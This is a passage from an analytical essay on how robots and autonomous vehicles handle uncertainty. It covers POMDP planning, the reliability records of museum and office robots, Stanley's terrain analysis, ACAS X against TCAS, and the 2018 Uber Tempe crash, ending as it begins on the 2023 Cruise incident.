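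Suppose the robot listens once and the sound comes from the left. The right-hand door is now safe with probability 85%, and opening it is worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 points. If a second sound also comes from the left, the probability rises to 0.85² ÷ (0.85² + 0.15²), or 97%, and opening the door is worth about +6.7 points. If the second sound comes from the right, the two cancel out and the probability returns to 50%. The robot's decision therefore depends on the lead, meaning how many more times it has heard the tiger on one side than on the other.

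| Lead when the robot opens a door | Chance that the door is safe | Value of opening it | Average result, including the cost of listening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | −45 | −45 |
| 1 | 85% | −6.5 | −7.5 |
| 2 | 97% | +6.7 | +4.0 |
| 3 | 99.5% | +9.4 | +5.2 |

A program that acts on the most probable state opens a door after one sound and loses 7.5 points on average. Even if it calculates the 85% correctly, it ignores the other 15% when it acts. A program with the same belief that waits for a lead of two gains 4 points on average, so the entire difference comes from how the programs choose their actions.

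If the robot faced only one pair of doors, waiting for a lead of three would be better still. But in the version that Kaelbling and colleagues solve, a new tiger and a new reward appear as soon as the robot opens a door, so extra listening delays the next reward. The optimal policy is then to wait for a lead of two, which earns about 1.08 points per step, counting each listen and each opening as one step. A lead of three earns about 0.98. If listening is only 65% accurate, the optimal lead is five.

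Programmers may not find such policies by intuition. *Probabilistic Planning for Behavior-Based Robots* (Atrash and Koenig, 2001) describes a police robot that searches rooms for wounded hostages. Half the rooms contain terrorists. The robot earns 100 points for entering a room without terrorists, loses 500 for entering one with terrorists and loses 50 for moving on. Listening at the door loses 5 points and fails to detect terrorists 20% of the time when they are there. Atrash and Koenig state, without giving data on users, that people typically program the robot to listen once. If it hears nothing, there is still a 17% chance that the room contains terrorists, so entering gains nothing on average. Listening once scores −1,246 over the long run, while the optimal plan, which enters only after the robot has listened three times and heard nothing, scores +375.

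The Tiger policy also complicates the case for explicit uncertainty, because a robot can follow it without storing any probabilities while it runs. The robot needs only a counter that goes up for a sound on the left and down for a sound on the right, and it opens a door when the count reaches plus or minus two. Kaelbling and colleagues show how to extract small controllers of this kind from the solutions to some POMDPs. A robot using this counter acts exactly as well as one that updates a belief at every step. Someone still had to reason about probabilities to find the right threshold, and would have to do so again if the microphone got worse. Good behaviour under uncertainty therefore doesn't prove that a machine stores a belief, since an engineer could have accounted for the uncertainty when designing its rule.

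### Why robots could not compute the best policy

A tracking program updates only the belief that the robot's actual history has produced. A planner has to consider the beliefs that might arise from every possible action and every observation that could follow it. In the Tiger problem, with three actions and two possible sounds, there are 27 different two-step plans, 2,187 three-step plans, and more than 600 trillion five-step plans. Kaelbling and colleagues reduce the number to consider with an algorithm that looks for the plans that are best for at least one belief, which are usually few.

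Exact methods could not handle a robot in a building. A belief over 450,000 grid cells assigns a probability to each cell, and an exact policy must cover every combination of values those probabilities could take. Thrun wrote in 2000 that the best exact methods could handle about 100 states and plan no more than five steps ahead. Faster computers alone were unlikely to make exact planning practical at that scale, because the general problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

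Designers therefore gave up the exact policy and kept whatever part of the calculation was feasible to compute. Atrash and Koenig used the exact method only for high-level choices, such as whether to enter a room, and left the driving to ordinary reactive software. Their problem had two states, and a planner could often solve problems of that size in seconds.

Sutton and Barto, in *Partial Observability*, list a shortcut called QMDP, which ignores the observation model during planning. The program calculates what each action would be worth if the state were known, then averages those values, weighted by the belief. The aircraft system ACAS X takes a similar average over its sample states. The average accounts for a small chance of disaster, so it would stop a robot from opening a door that it is only 85% sure is safe. But QMDP ignores the value of the information an action yields. If the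 Tiger robot could also wait without penalty, QMDP would rate waiting above listening, which loses a point, and the robot would wait forever.

Another method does the reverse and chooses the movement that should reduce uncertainty the most at the next step. *Active Sensing*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Washington, reports tests on a robot that had to find its own position. The robot succeeded in all 20 runs when it chose movements in a similar way, weighing how much each would help against the effort of getting there. When it moved at random, it failed in 9 runs out of 10. Random movement is a weak baseline, and 20 successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 14%, but the gap is too large to be chance. Looking only one step ahead also has a drawback. If the only distinctive landmark is at the far end of a building, no single step towards it reduces the uncertainty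 much, so the robot may never go there.

### How Minerva used its belief

Minerva was a robot that guided visitors around the Smithsonian's National Museum of American History in 1998. It had no sensor that could detect a staircase, and its sensors consistently missed the glass cases around some exhibits. Its designers marked these hazards on the map, but the robot could avoid them only if it had a good idea of where it was, and crowds blocked its sensors almost constantly. Thrun adds that visitors often tried to confuse the robot or push it towards the stairs.

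Minerva kept away from any place that had more than a 1% chance of being a hazard its sensors could not see, such as an escalator. Suppose that stretch 9 of the ten-stretch corridor is the top of a staircase. After the second door reading, the robot is most probably at stretch 6, and a program that acts only on this best guess will move it one metre forward. But the belief also gives stretch 8 a probability of 6.9%, so the move has a roughly 7% chance of ending on the stairs. Under the 1% rule, the robot has to take more readings before it moves.

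The rule takes much less computation than solving a POMDP, because it needs only one sum over the current belief and no planning ahead. It also ignores how much the robot would gain by moving, which is reasonable when a fall is so much worse than a delay. But the 1% limit is only as reliable as the belief used to calculate the risk. If the program gives the robot's true position a probability of 0.1%, the rule will let the robot drive into a hazard there.

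Minerva also planned its routes to avoid getting lost. Sailors without satellite navigation often stay within sight of land, and *Coastal Navigation* (Roy, Burgard and colleagues, 1998) applied the same idea to the museum, where the middle of the main hall was too far from the walls for the robot's sensors to be of much use. Before the robot set out, a program simulated the readings the robot would probably get in each cell of the map, ran the Bayes filter on them and calculated the *entropy* of the resulting belief, a measure of how widely the probability is spread. The program also allowed for visitors, assuming that a longer laser beam was more likely to hit someone. These calculations took three hours on a desktop computer of the time. The route planner then looked for the path with the lowest total of travel penalties and entropy, usually in less than a tenth of a second.

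In one comparison, Minerva drove between the same two points four times with each of two planners while its laser range was limited to three metres. The shortest-path planner covered 87.0 metres, and the coastal planner, which followed the walls, covered 109.8, or 26% more. Average entropy was 4.4 with the shortest-path planner and 3.3 with the coastal planner, a difference equivalent to dividing the number of equally likely positions by two or three, depending on the logarithm used. When Roy and colleagues connected a camera that pointed at the ceiling, the coastal planner routed the robot under the ceiling lights instead of along the walls.

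Better sensors could achieve the same result as the coastal planner. Roy and colleagues found that with a laser range of 50 metres, the shortest path left the robot no more uncertain about its position than the coastal path did. The planner was valuable because Minerva's sensors were poorly suited to its building.

The 1998 planner added up the entropy along the route, so it could not represent a detour that would reduce the robot's uncertainty. Its designers acknowledged this flaw. Roy and Thrun's *Coastal Navigation with Mobile Robots* corrected it by treating uncertainty as a fourth coordinate alongside the robot's location and heading. The planner could then send the robot towards an obstacle to re-establish its position before it crossed open floor to the goal.

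Roy and Thrun assumed that the belief always had a single hump, which kept the calculation manageable. But beliefs with several humps are common, which is why Minerva's tracking program stored a full grid. Two narrow humps at opposite ends of a museum can have the same entropy as one slightly wider hump, yet the robot should act differently in each case. Roy and Thrun acknowledged this and did not settle how many numbers would describe the uncertainty well enough. Thrun later wrote that the coastal planner also succeeded more often than planners that ignore uncertainty, but the experiments in both coastal navigation papers measured the robot's uncertainty about its position, not how many trips failed.

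## How reliable were the robots that did this?

Most failure counts for probabilistic robots come from daily use in offices and museums, where the builders kept logs. One of the earliest long logs is for Xavier, an office robot at Carnegie Mellon University that ran Simmons and Koenig's program.

### Xavier's office trips

People used a web page to send Xavier to offices in its building. Xavier's builders originally set up the web experiment to test the new navigation program (Simmons, Lopez Fernandez and colleagues, 2000, *Lessons Learned from Xavier*). From December 1995 to July 1996, the robot reached its destination in 1,758 of 1,872 tasks, or 94%. The monthly success rate ranged from 90% in January to 99% in July. The builders blamed many of the 114 failures on hardware and the wireless link. If we assume that half had such causes, navigation failed in about 3% of tasks.

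A success rate of 94% means that one task in 16 fails and that five tasks in a row have about a 73% chance of all succeeding. This is reliable enough for carrying post if someone is around to rescue the robot.

A 94% success rate does not by itself show that the new program was better than the landmark-based one it replaced. The abstracts of the main papers on Xavier, from 1997, 1998 and 2000, give no success rate for the old program, and it may not have done much worse on these trips. By January 1997, the robot had travelled more than 110 kilometres to serve over 2,500 requests (Simmons, Goodwin and colleagues, *Xavier*, 1997), or about 44 metres per request. A robot might pass five junctions in that distance. If a landmark-following program committed to a wrong guess at one junction in 100, it would spoil only about 5% of such trips.

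Koenig and Simmons (1998), in *Xavier*, argue that the robot is "never completely lost" because it always has some belief about its position. This is true by construction, since a Bayes filter always produces a set of probabilities, but we can't learn from it how often the filter put most of the probability in the wrong place.

### Rhino and Minerva

Rhino gave tours of the Deutsches Museum Bonn for six days in 1997. The museum was harder to navigate than an office. *Experiences with an interactive museum tour-guide robot* (Burgard, Cremers and colleagues, 1999) reports that there were sometimes more than a hundred people around the robot. Its sensors couldn't reliably detect the glass cases, and some exhibits stood on metal plates too low for the sensors to register. Visitors left stools in its way. Some tried and failed to push it towards a staircase, or to make it lose its position by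 lining up to look like a wall.

Over 47 hours of operation, Rhino travelled 18.6 kilometres and served 2,400 requests. It left six unfulfilled, five because of scheduled battery changes, so its success rate was 99.75%. It also had six collisions, all at low speed and without damage. One happened because the localization software did not calculate the robot's position accurately enough. Burgard and colleagues attributed the other five to hardware failures, often from batteries they had changed too late, and to obstacles missing from the hand-made map.

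One collision from faulty localization in 47 hours is impressive for a robot in a crowd, but one collision is too few to estimate the rate precisely. If such collisions happen at random, the true average could plausibly be as high as one every 10 hours. Six days is also too short to reveal problems that appear once a month.

The 99.75% figure is less informative than it looks. Burgard and colleagues describe the 2,400 both as tour requests and as exhibits explained, and the robot travelled only about 8 metres for each one. When several web users asked for the same exhibit, the robot could satisfy them all with one visit, so one successful drive could count several times.

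Minerva, the museum robot in Washington, covered 44 kilometres in two weeks in 1998, more than twice Rhino's distance. This shows endurance, but its team could not count the failures, so its failure rate is unknown.

### Five months at an exhibition

The RoboX tour guides at the Swiss national exhibition of 2002 ran for about 280 times as many hours as Rhino. Over 159 days, up to 11 of them worked at the same time in a space of 320 square metres. *Designing a Secure and Robust Mobile Interacting Robot for the Long Term* (Tomatis, Terrien and colleagues) reports 13,313 hours of operation, 3,316 kilometres travelled and more than 680,000 visitors.

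RoboX located itself with a form of Kalman filter. Its designers had added a search for alternative positions so that the robot could recover if it lost track of where it was. It therefore belongs with the robots that represent uncertainty, although its method differed from Rhino's grid.

The robots had 4,086 critical failures, meaning failures that stopped a robot until a person intervened. That is one every 3.3 hours of operation.

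| Source of the failure | Critical failures | Average hours between them |
|---|---|---|
| Computer that ran speech, face and tour script | 3,216 | 4.1 |
| Navigation computer: robot lost its position | 504 | 26 |
| Navigation computer: software errors | 190 | 70 |
| Hardware | 176 | 76 |

The robots lost their position 504 times, mainly because visitors or untrained staff moved them by hand without first disconnecting the motors. The wheel measurements then no longer matched the robot's real movement, and the localization program could not handle an error that large. This is called the kidnapped robot problem, and at this exhibition it arose in ordinary use. Although the robots were designed to recover their position themselves, they still needed human help about once every 26 hours.

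The mean time between critical failures rose from 1.4 hours in the first three weeks to 4.6 hours over the rest of the exhibition. Tomatis and colleagues attribute the early failures to development delays that left the software still in testing when the exhibition opened. The worst faults were in the program that ran the tour script. The improvement came mainly from debugging, as engineers watched the robots fail and fixed the faults they found.

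Even after that improvement, the staff intervened about 25 times in a day with ten robots. Most interventions were as simple as restarting a program with a double-click. Only five in the whole period involved replacing a motor amplifier.

Other faults took weeks to appear. In the fifth week, the heat in the hall made some of the laser scanners fail. The obstacle avoidance program kept receiving the last scan from before the failure, so the robot ran into the next object in its path. The engineers then added a check to the robot's safety monitoring program. Simmons had recommended this kind of repair in 1994, adding a monitor for a problem nobody had anticipated. A belief about the robot's position would not have helped, because the fault was in the data that reached a different program.

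In later work, published in 2010, the robotics company Willow Garage tested a robot's endurance by having it drive a marathon, 26.2 miles (42 kilometres), around a working office. If the robot had no navigation failures in that distance, the rule of three puts an upper limit on its failure rate of about one per 14 kilometres. RoboX lost its position about once every 6.6 kilometres, but it was working among crowds that pushed it around. The marathon also ended at a set distance, so it is better evidence of what the robot could do on a good run than of how often it would fail in a year of work.

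### Robots in the field

Builders of tour-guide robots had reason to publish their successes, but Jennifer Carlson and Robin Murphy, at the University of South Florida, spent two years recording the failures of 13 robots of seven models from three manufacturers. *Reliability analysis of mobile robots* (Carlson and Murphy, 2003) reports a mean time between failures of 8 hours and an availability below 50%, meaning that the robots were fit for use less than half the time. Among robots used in the field, the platform caused 42% of failures and the control system caused 29%.

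A second analysis, *Follow-up analysis of mobile robot failures* (Carlson, Murphy and Nelson, 2004), covered 15 robots over three years and reported a mean of 24 hours between failures and an availability of 54%. The control system was now the most common source of failures, at 32%. Carlson and colleagues warned against using their averages to predict future failures, because the time between failures varied so widely. The threefold increase in the mean from a year earlier therefore may not mean that robots had become three times as reliable.

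*How UGVs physically fail in the field* (Carlson and Murphy, 2005) combined ten studies of robots used for military work and for urban search and rescue, including the response at the World Trade Center. The mean time between failures was 6 to 20 hours. In one study, half the failures came from effectors, the parts that move the robot or act on its surroundings. In another, 54% came from the control system. Some robots failed because their wireless link did not reach far enough or could not carry enough video.

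These figures don't provide a baseline for robots that navigate by point estimates. The problems with video links show that people were navigating at least some of the machines by remote control. Search and rescue is also much harder on a robot than working on a museum floor. "Control system" is a broad category, and a fault in it need not involve a wrong belief about the robot's position.

The field data show that much of a robot's unreliability can lie outside navigation. In the first study, the mean time between failures was 8 hours, and control system failures made up 29% of the total. If engineers had eliminated all of those, the mean would have risen only to about 11 hours. Better reasoning about position could account for only part of that gain, and it would not repair a broken track or extend the range of a radio.

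### What counts as a failure

Rhino collided with something about once every 8 hours, which matches Carlson and Murphy's first figure for the time between failures. But Rhino was more reliable than a robot that spent half its time under repair. Its collisions did no damage, and Burgard and colleagues report no significant downtime, by which they mean no interruption longer than an hour.

| Robots | Extent of the record | Measure | Result |
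|---|---|---|---|
| Xavier | 1,872 tasks | Tasks that reached the destination | 94% |
| Rhino | 47 hours, 18.6 km | Requests fulfilled | 99.75% |
| Minerva | Two weeks, 44 km | No count of failures | None |
| RoboX | 13,313 hours, 3,316 km | Time between stops that needed a person | 3.3 hours |
| Carlson and Murphy's first sample | 13 robots, two years | Time between failures | 8 hours |

The last column isn't a fair ranking of the robots, because the 94% and the 99.75% measure different tasks and Xavier's average trip was more than five times as long as Rhino's. Xavier failed a task roughly every 700 metres, while Rhino left a request unfulfilled about every 3 kilometres, or once in 18.6 kilometres if battery changes don't count. The gap is still large, but the robots differed in nearly everything, including how much help was nearby.

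The measure can change even within one robot's record. Xavier served over 2,500 requests in its first 110 kilometres, or about one every 44 metres. By 2000, it had received nearly 40,000 requests and travelled 240 kilometres, or about 6 metres per request. Many of the later requests probably did not lead to a trip of their own. Dividing failed trips by requests received would make the robot look far more reliable than it was.

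RoboX's reliability also depends on what counts as a failure. Tomatis and colleagues give the navigation computer a mean time between failures of 70 hours, counting only software errors. Counting the times a robot lost its position as well lowers the figure to 19 hours. They reason that a lost position was not a software failure, because people had violated the program's assumptions. This distinction helps an engineer decide what to fix, but the robot stops either way, and an exhibition robot has to work among people who push it. So 19 hours seems the fairer number for judging whether explicit uncertainty makes robots reliable.

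Carlson's 2004 master's thesis, *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field*, also notes that the field robots' range of 6 to 20 hours between failures depends on what counts as a failure. A threefold difference between two studies may therefore have little to do with the machines.

The builders also chose the criteria, kept the logs and assigned the causes. They may have done this honestly; Tomatis and colleagues, for instance, published more than 4,000 failures of a robot made by a spin-off from their own laboratory. But an observer with less at stake might have blamed Rhino's late battery changes on a system that let its batteries run down, rather than on staff neglect. Failed deployments are also less likely to become papers.

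Arras and Burgard (2002) wrote in the introduction to *Robots in Exhibitions* that exhibitions apply less severe standards than industry and that poor performance may go unnoticed. This was candid, since Burgard had helped build Rhino. Most visitors to the Bonn museum cared more about how the robot interacted with them than about how it navigated.

Robotics had no shared standard to settle these differences. Stancliff, Dolan and Trebi-Ollennu (2005), in *Towards a Predictive Model of Mobile Robot Reliability*, called mobile robots "notoriously unreliable" and noted that their designers made little use of existing reliability engineering methods. *Planning to Fail*, a thesis on the same problem, found very little formal discussion of reliability in the robotics literature.

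### Other reasons for the improvement

Computers became much faster over the same years. Xavier began with 486 processors, and the Carnegie Mellon University Robotics Institute lists two 400 MHz computers and one 1 GHz computer among the robot's later equipment. Faster machines let any program, whether or not it maintained a belief, process more sensor readings per second and react sooner to an obstacle.

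Rhino's sensors and maps contributed too. It carried laser scanners, sonar, infrared sensors and touch panels. Its builders gave it a hand-made map that marked the staircase and other hazards its sensors could not detect, and they corrected the map when a collision showed that something was missing. That map would also have helped a robot with a single position estimate, as long as the estimate was right. Rhino updated its map as it travelled, so it could plan a detour when someone left a stool in the way.

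*The Mobot Museum Robot Installations* (Nourbakhsh, Kunz and Willeke, 2003) describes the tour guides that ran longest, four robots deployed in public spaces over five years with a combined operating time of more than seven years. According to Tomatis and colleagues, these robots found their position from artificial landmarks, and all but one followed a fixed set of one-way routes. One robot, Chips, worked in a Pittsburgh museum marked with bright orange and green signs, which did the same job as the beacons that guided TRC's hospital courier. When people blocked its sensors, Chips usually waited for them to move.

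Seven years of operation doesn't tell us how often the robots failed. They could also do less than Rhino, which could choose its own way through an unmodified museum, while Chips had to stay on its path. But for a museum that only wants reliable tours, putting up a few coloured signs may be a simpler solution than computing a probability for every position on the floor.

*NaviGates* is a more direct challenge, because its robot worked in ordinary office buildings. It describes a deliberately simple navigation system, "neither multitiered nor AI-based", on a small commercial robot. The robot navigated reliably during working hours in several buildings in the San Francisco Bay Area, planned new routes around obstructions and avoided staircases. This shows that good results in an office are weak evidence for any particular method. It doesn't prove that a point estimate was enough, because a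 simple program may still keep track of alternatives in some form.

### How much credit explicit uncertainty deserves

The best argument for explicit uncertainty is that the robots could locate themselves from scratch. Rhino often had to do this, like the robot in the ten-stretch corridor, because its operators put it down somewhere in the museum without entering its position. This ability is hard to attribute to faster processors or better sensors, because a single laser scan, however accurate, may fit several places in a building equally well.

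Burgard and colleagues also report that Rhino's localization worked when people corrupted more than half of the sensor readings. In their experience, robots with probabilistic representations recovered more easily from false beliefs. They say visitors' tricks failed to confuse Rhino because its methods did not base decisions on the latest readings alone. That explanation is plausible, but a program that remembers a single position also uses more than its latest readings, so the visitors' failure to confuse Rhino does not show that a probabilistic representation resists such tricks better.

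Storing a belief was not enough either. Burgard and colleagues say that the basic form of their localization method would have failed in the crowds without an added step to discard readings that probably came from people. Rhino's record is therefore partly due to an engineering fix that departed from the theory, although the program used the belief to decide which readings to discard.

The failures that remained don't show how much the probabilistic method helped. Faulty localization caused only one of Rhino's six collisions, and lost positions made up only 12% of RoboX's critical failures. The method may have prevented many localization failures, or the building, map and sensors may have made such failures rare for any competent program. Only a side-by-side test with a single-estimate program could distinguish these explanations, and none of these deployments included one.

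Explicit uncertainty arguably deserves much of the credit for robots that could find their position in crowded, unmodified buildings. However, a lost robot needs a record of the alternatives, and Engelson's mapping program had kept one without probabilities. It is unknown how much explicit uncertainty contributed to how seldom robots failed in those buildings.

The RoboX figures suggest that better localization would have made the robots only slightly more reliable. If they had never lost their position, the mean time between critical failures over the whole exhibition would have risen from 3.3 hours to 3.7. If the computer that ran the speech and the tour script had never failed, the mean time would have risen to about 15 hours.

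## What do aircraft and driverless cars add to the record?

Two later projects came closer to the side-by-side comparison that the office and museum robots never had. The builders of a driverless car compared two ways of detecting obstacles on the same laser data, and aviation engineers ran two collision avoidance programs through the same simulated encounters. Public investigations have also traced individual driverless car failures almost second by second.

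### Stanley's phantom obstacles

Stanley, a driverless car built by Thrun's team at Stanford, won the 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge, a desert race run by the US defence research agency. Five laser scanners on the roof swept the ground ahead, which the software divided into a grid. In the simplest version, the software treated a grid cell as an obstacle if two nearby laser points differed in height by more than a fixed threshold, such as 15 centimetres.

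This went wrong whenever the software misjudged the car's tilt. An error of half a degree moves a point 20 metres away up or down by about 17 centimetres, which is enough to make flat ground look like an obstacle. With the 15-centimetre threshold, the software labelled 12.6% of the drivable test area as obstacles. Some of these false obstacles were large enough to force the car off the road.

The team found that the false height differences depended on the time between the two laser readings. Readings taken close together share nearly the same tilt error, so the difference between them is accurate, but the error drifts as the car bounces. The improved software therefore treated each height difference as uncertain, with a variance proportional to the elapsed time. A gap four times as long doubled the typical error. The software marked an obstacle only if the difference passed a probabilistic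 test that accounted for this error. A learning algorithm tuned the test's settings on examples of safe ground that a human had driven over.

On separate test data, the false obstacles fell from 12.6% of the drivable area to 0.002%, a factor of about 6,000. The software still reported obstacles off the road, where the share of ground it labelled as obstacles hardly changed, from 22.6% to 22.0%. Most of that ground was flat too, so even perfect software would not have labelled all of it as obstacles. *Probabilistic Terrain Analysis For High-Speed Desert Driving* (Thrun, Montemerlo and Aron, 2006) calls the method essential to the car's record time over the course.

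This is the clearest measured benefit from representing uncertainty in any of the robots so far, since the sensors and terrain were the same in both conditions. But the comparison introduced the probabilistic test and the tuning together, so a well-tuned fixed threshold might have removed some of the phantoms by itself. It also measured mislabelled ground, not failed trips. The team knew of tilt sensors accurate enough to avoid the problem, but they cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

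Stanley's software also soon dropped the alternatives. Once a cell failed the test, the software marked it as an obstacle and stopped testing it. The rest of the system received a map that labelled each cell "drivable", "occupied" or "unknown". So the gain came from weighing the uncertainty properly before committing, not from committing later.

The team also handled some uncertainty with simple rules. The lasers could detect obstacles only about 22 metres ahead, while a camera could pick out road surface at 70 metres but made more mistakes. The software never used the camera to steer. If the camera found no clear corridor within 40 metres, the car slowed to 25 mph (40 km/h), a speed at which it could rely on the lasers alone.

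### From hand-written rules to an optimised table

Airliners provide a harder test because collisions between them are already rare. TCAS II, the collision avoidance system on today's airliners, follows rules that engineers wrote by hand. It extends the paths of both aircraft in straight lines and calculates how soon they will be closest and how far apart they will be at that point. If both figures are small enough, it models a standard climb and a standard descent, assuming that the pilot reacts after exactly five seconds. It picks whichever direction gives more separation, then advises the gentlest manoeuvre that keeps the aircraft far enough apart. Many extra rules compensate for noisy sensors and unpredictable pilots. Kochenderfer noted in *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (2010) that nobody could explain some of these rules any more.

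A 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany, showed the weakness of the straight-line prediction. TCAS told one crew to climb and the other to descend. The first crew instead followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend, so both aircraft descended and collided. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012) argue in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* that the crash would not have happened if TCAS had detected that the first crew was not complying and reversed its advice to the other crew. Engineers later added a rule for this situation.

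ACAS X, which MIT Lincoln Laboratory developed with other organisations for the FAA, replaces the rules with a table of penalties. Its designers assign a large penalty to a near collision and small ones to issuing an advisory, strengthening it or reversing it. They also supply a probabilistic model of how aircraft move and how long pilots take to respond. A computer then works backwards from the moment of a possible collision. For each situation, it calculates the average penalty for every action, using the penalties already calculated for the situations that might follow. The model may need as many as 10 million states, but in 2012 the calculation took about ten minutes on a desktop computer and produced a table of about 300 megabytes. In flight, the software updates the probabilities of the aircraft's possible positions and speeds every second and uses them to average the table's penalties,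 following the QMDP shortcut.

When the other aircraft is at almost the same altitude and there is still time, the best action in the table is often to wait briefly before giving an instruction. It isn't yet clear which aircraft will end up higher, so an early instruction might be wrong. This surprised engineers who had worked for years on TCAS, which has no such delay. The delay in ACAS X followed from the probabilities and penalties used to compute the table, without anyone writing a rule for it.

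### How much safer is ACAS X?

Kochenderfer and colleagues tested both systems on recorded and simulated encounters. Of the near collisions that would happen with no system, about 9% remained with TCAS and just under 5% with ACAS X, which they report as a 47% reduction in risk. ACAS X also issued 40% fewer alerts. It did worse when aircraft approached closely spaced parallel runways, issuing 2,783 more advisories than TCAS, an increase of more than a third. Kochenderfer and colleagues attribute this to the model, which did not include parallel approaches. The computer had optimised the table for aircraft that might drift in any direction, which pilots lining up with neighbouring runways do not do.

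*European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022), from the European air navigation organisation EUROCONTROL, compares the version for large airliners with the latest version of TCAS. The simulated encounters represented about thirty billion flight hours, ten times as many as a direct test of the FAA's one-in-a-billion target would need.

| Measure | ACAS Xa compared with TCAS II version 7.1 |
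|---|---|
| Safety benefit when pilots follow the advice | 16% to 24% greater |
| Safety benefit when one pilot ignores it | About 47% greater |
| Number of advisories to manoeuvre | About 60% lower |
| Very close encounters that trigger an advisory | 85%, against 97% for TCAS |

In the missed encounters in the last row, the aircraft closed on each other very slowly, and EUROCONTROL found that these misses did not harm safety. TCAS was slightly better between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft were equipped. ACAS Xa also gave pilots less than five seconds' warning before an advisory in 104 encounters between an equipped and an unequipped aircraft, compared with 71 for TCAS.

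These results favour ACAS X, but they don't isolate the effect of its belief. Katz and colleagues separate uncertainty about where the aircraft are now, which the belief represents, from uncertainty about what they will do next, which the designers build into the table. The largest safety gain appeared when a pilot ignored the advice, and it probably came more from the model of future behaviour than from the belief about present positions. The designers also replaced hand-written rules with a computer search for the best policy, a change that might have improved TCAS even with point estimates. Running the ACAS X table on a single best guess of the positions would show how much the belief adds.

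TCAS is evidence that a system can be reliable without explicit uncertainty, because its decision rules act on point estimates. According to Katz and colleagues, TCAS cut the risk of a mid-air collision in earlier simulations by a factor of about 8 when one aircraft had it, and about 62 when both had it and their pilots responded. It also contributed to the fall in the collision rate for jet transport aircraft, which dropped by a factor of nearly 100 between 1970 and 2025. In MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Can AI replace air traffic controllers* (2025), the laboratory's James Kuchar calls TCAS "extremely successful but also very rigid". The main complaint about it is false alarms. In some settings, more than 80% of its alerts occurred during normal procedures with no risk of collision.

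ACAS X has only begun to enter service. Since 10 March 2025, European Union law has allowed airliners to carry either ACAS Xa or the current TCAS, FlightGlobal reported. ACAS X has also arrived in United States airspace, according to an article from the International Federation of Airworthiness. Collisions are so rare that it will take decades to confirm the simulations with data from service.

The airliner version, ACAS Xa, may also be unable to prevent some collisions. Autonomy Global's *ACAS X Takes Aviation Safety to a Higher Level* describes an MIT simulation of the January 2025 collision between an airliner and a helicopter over Washington. Of the systems tested, only the helicopter version of ACAS X consistently avoided the crash. But collision avoidance systems suppress their alerts near the ground, and a system's belief about nearby aircraft can't help pilots who get no alert. The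 House Armed Services Committee's *ALERT Act Section-by-Section* (2026) describes a bill that would require the FAA to study whether ACAS Xa could give alerts at lower altitudes.

### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 45 mph (72 km/h), with one employee in the driver's seat to supervise. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2019 that the car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 350 feet (107 metres) away, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

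| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
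| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly in its path |

The software could generate several possible paths for each object, but it based them all on a single classification. Whenever that classification changed, it stopped using the object's earlier positions. Without those positions it could not measure the woman's speed, so it often predicted that she would stay where she was. When a classification lasted long enough to build up a new history, the software predicted that she would travel along the road, as vehicles and bicycles usually do.

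Uber's software readily changed its classification of her, and with every change it discarded the evidence of her movement too soon. This was a different mistake from that of the robot in the corridor, which held on to a wrong position. Judging by the width of the road, she walked roughly 9 metres across it in those 5.6 seconds. A line through a few of her past positions would probably have shown where she was going, however the software classified her.

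Storing a probability for each classification might have helped, because "pedestrian" would have remained a possibility, but it might not have been enough. Uber's software could not assign the goal of crossing the road to a pedestrian who was away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only from her observed speed, and to calculate that it needed the past positions it discarded whenever an object's classification changed. Uber later changed the software to keep those positions and to include crossing outside a crosswalk among a pedestrian's possible goals. Neither change requires probabilities. When Uber simulated the crash with software from September 2018, the car recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. That version included other changes too, so the simulation can't show which one mattered most.

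The software did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed the car not to brake for the first second of an emergency, in case the alarm was false or the supervisor took over. If hard braking could no longer prevent the crash after that second, the car would sound an alert and slow down only gradually. It hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h). By a rough calculation, it would have hit her at under 20 mph if it had braked at its permitted maximum as soon as the software predicted the collision, assuming the brakes took no time to build up force.

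Uber added this one-second pause because its software, like Stanley's first obstacle test, produced too many false alarms. But the pause delayed every emergency response, whether or not the hazard was real.

The NTSB named the supervisor's failure to watch the road, rather than the software, as the probable cause. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds. The investigators concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. They listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of supervisors and failure to guard against their inattention as contributing causes, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. A few months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one. The investigators also cited the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk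 while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

Uber had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo built into the car, to avoid possible interference between the two radar systems. Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, later recreated the crash on a closed course with a standard Volvo of the same model. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. A second, independent system could therefore have prevented the death or reduced the force of the impact, even with the same classification errors.

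### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi ran over her, then dragged her along the street while trying to pull over. She survived with serious injuries. Koopman (2024) describes two investigations that Cruise commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what the company's staff knew and told regulators, and the engineering firm Exponent examined the technical causes.

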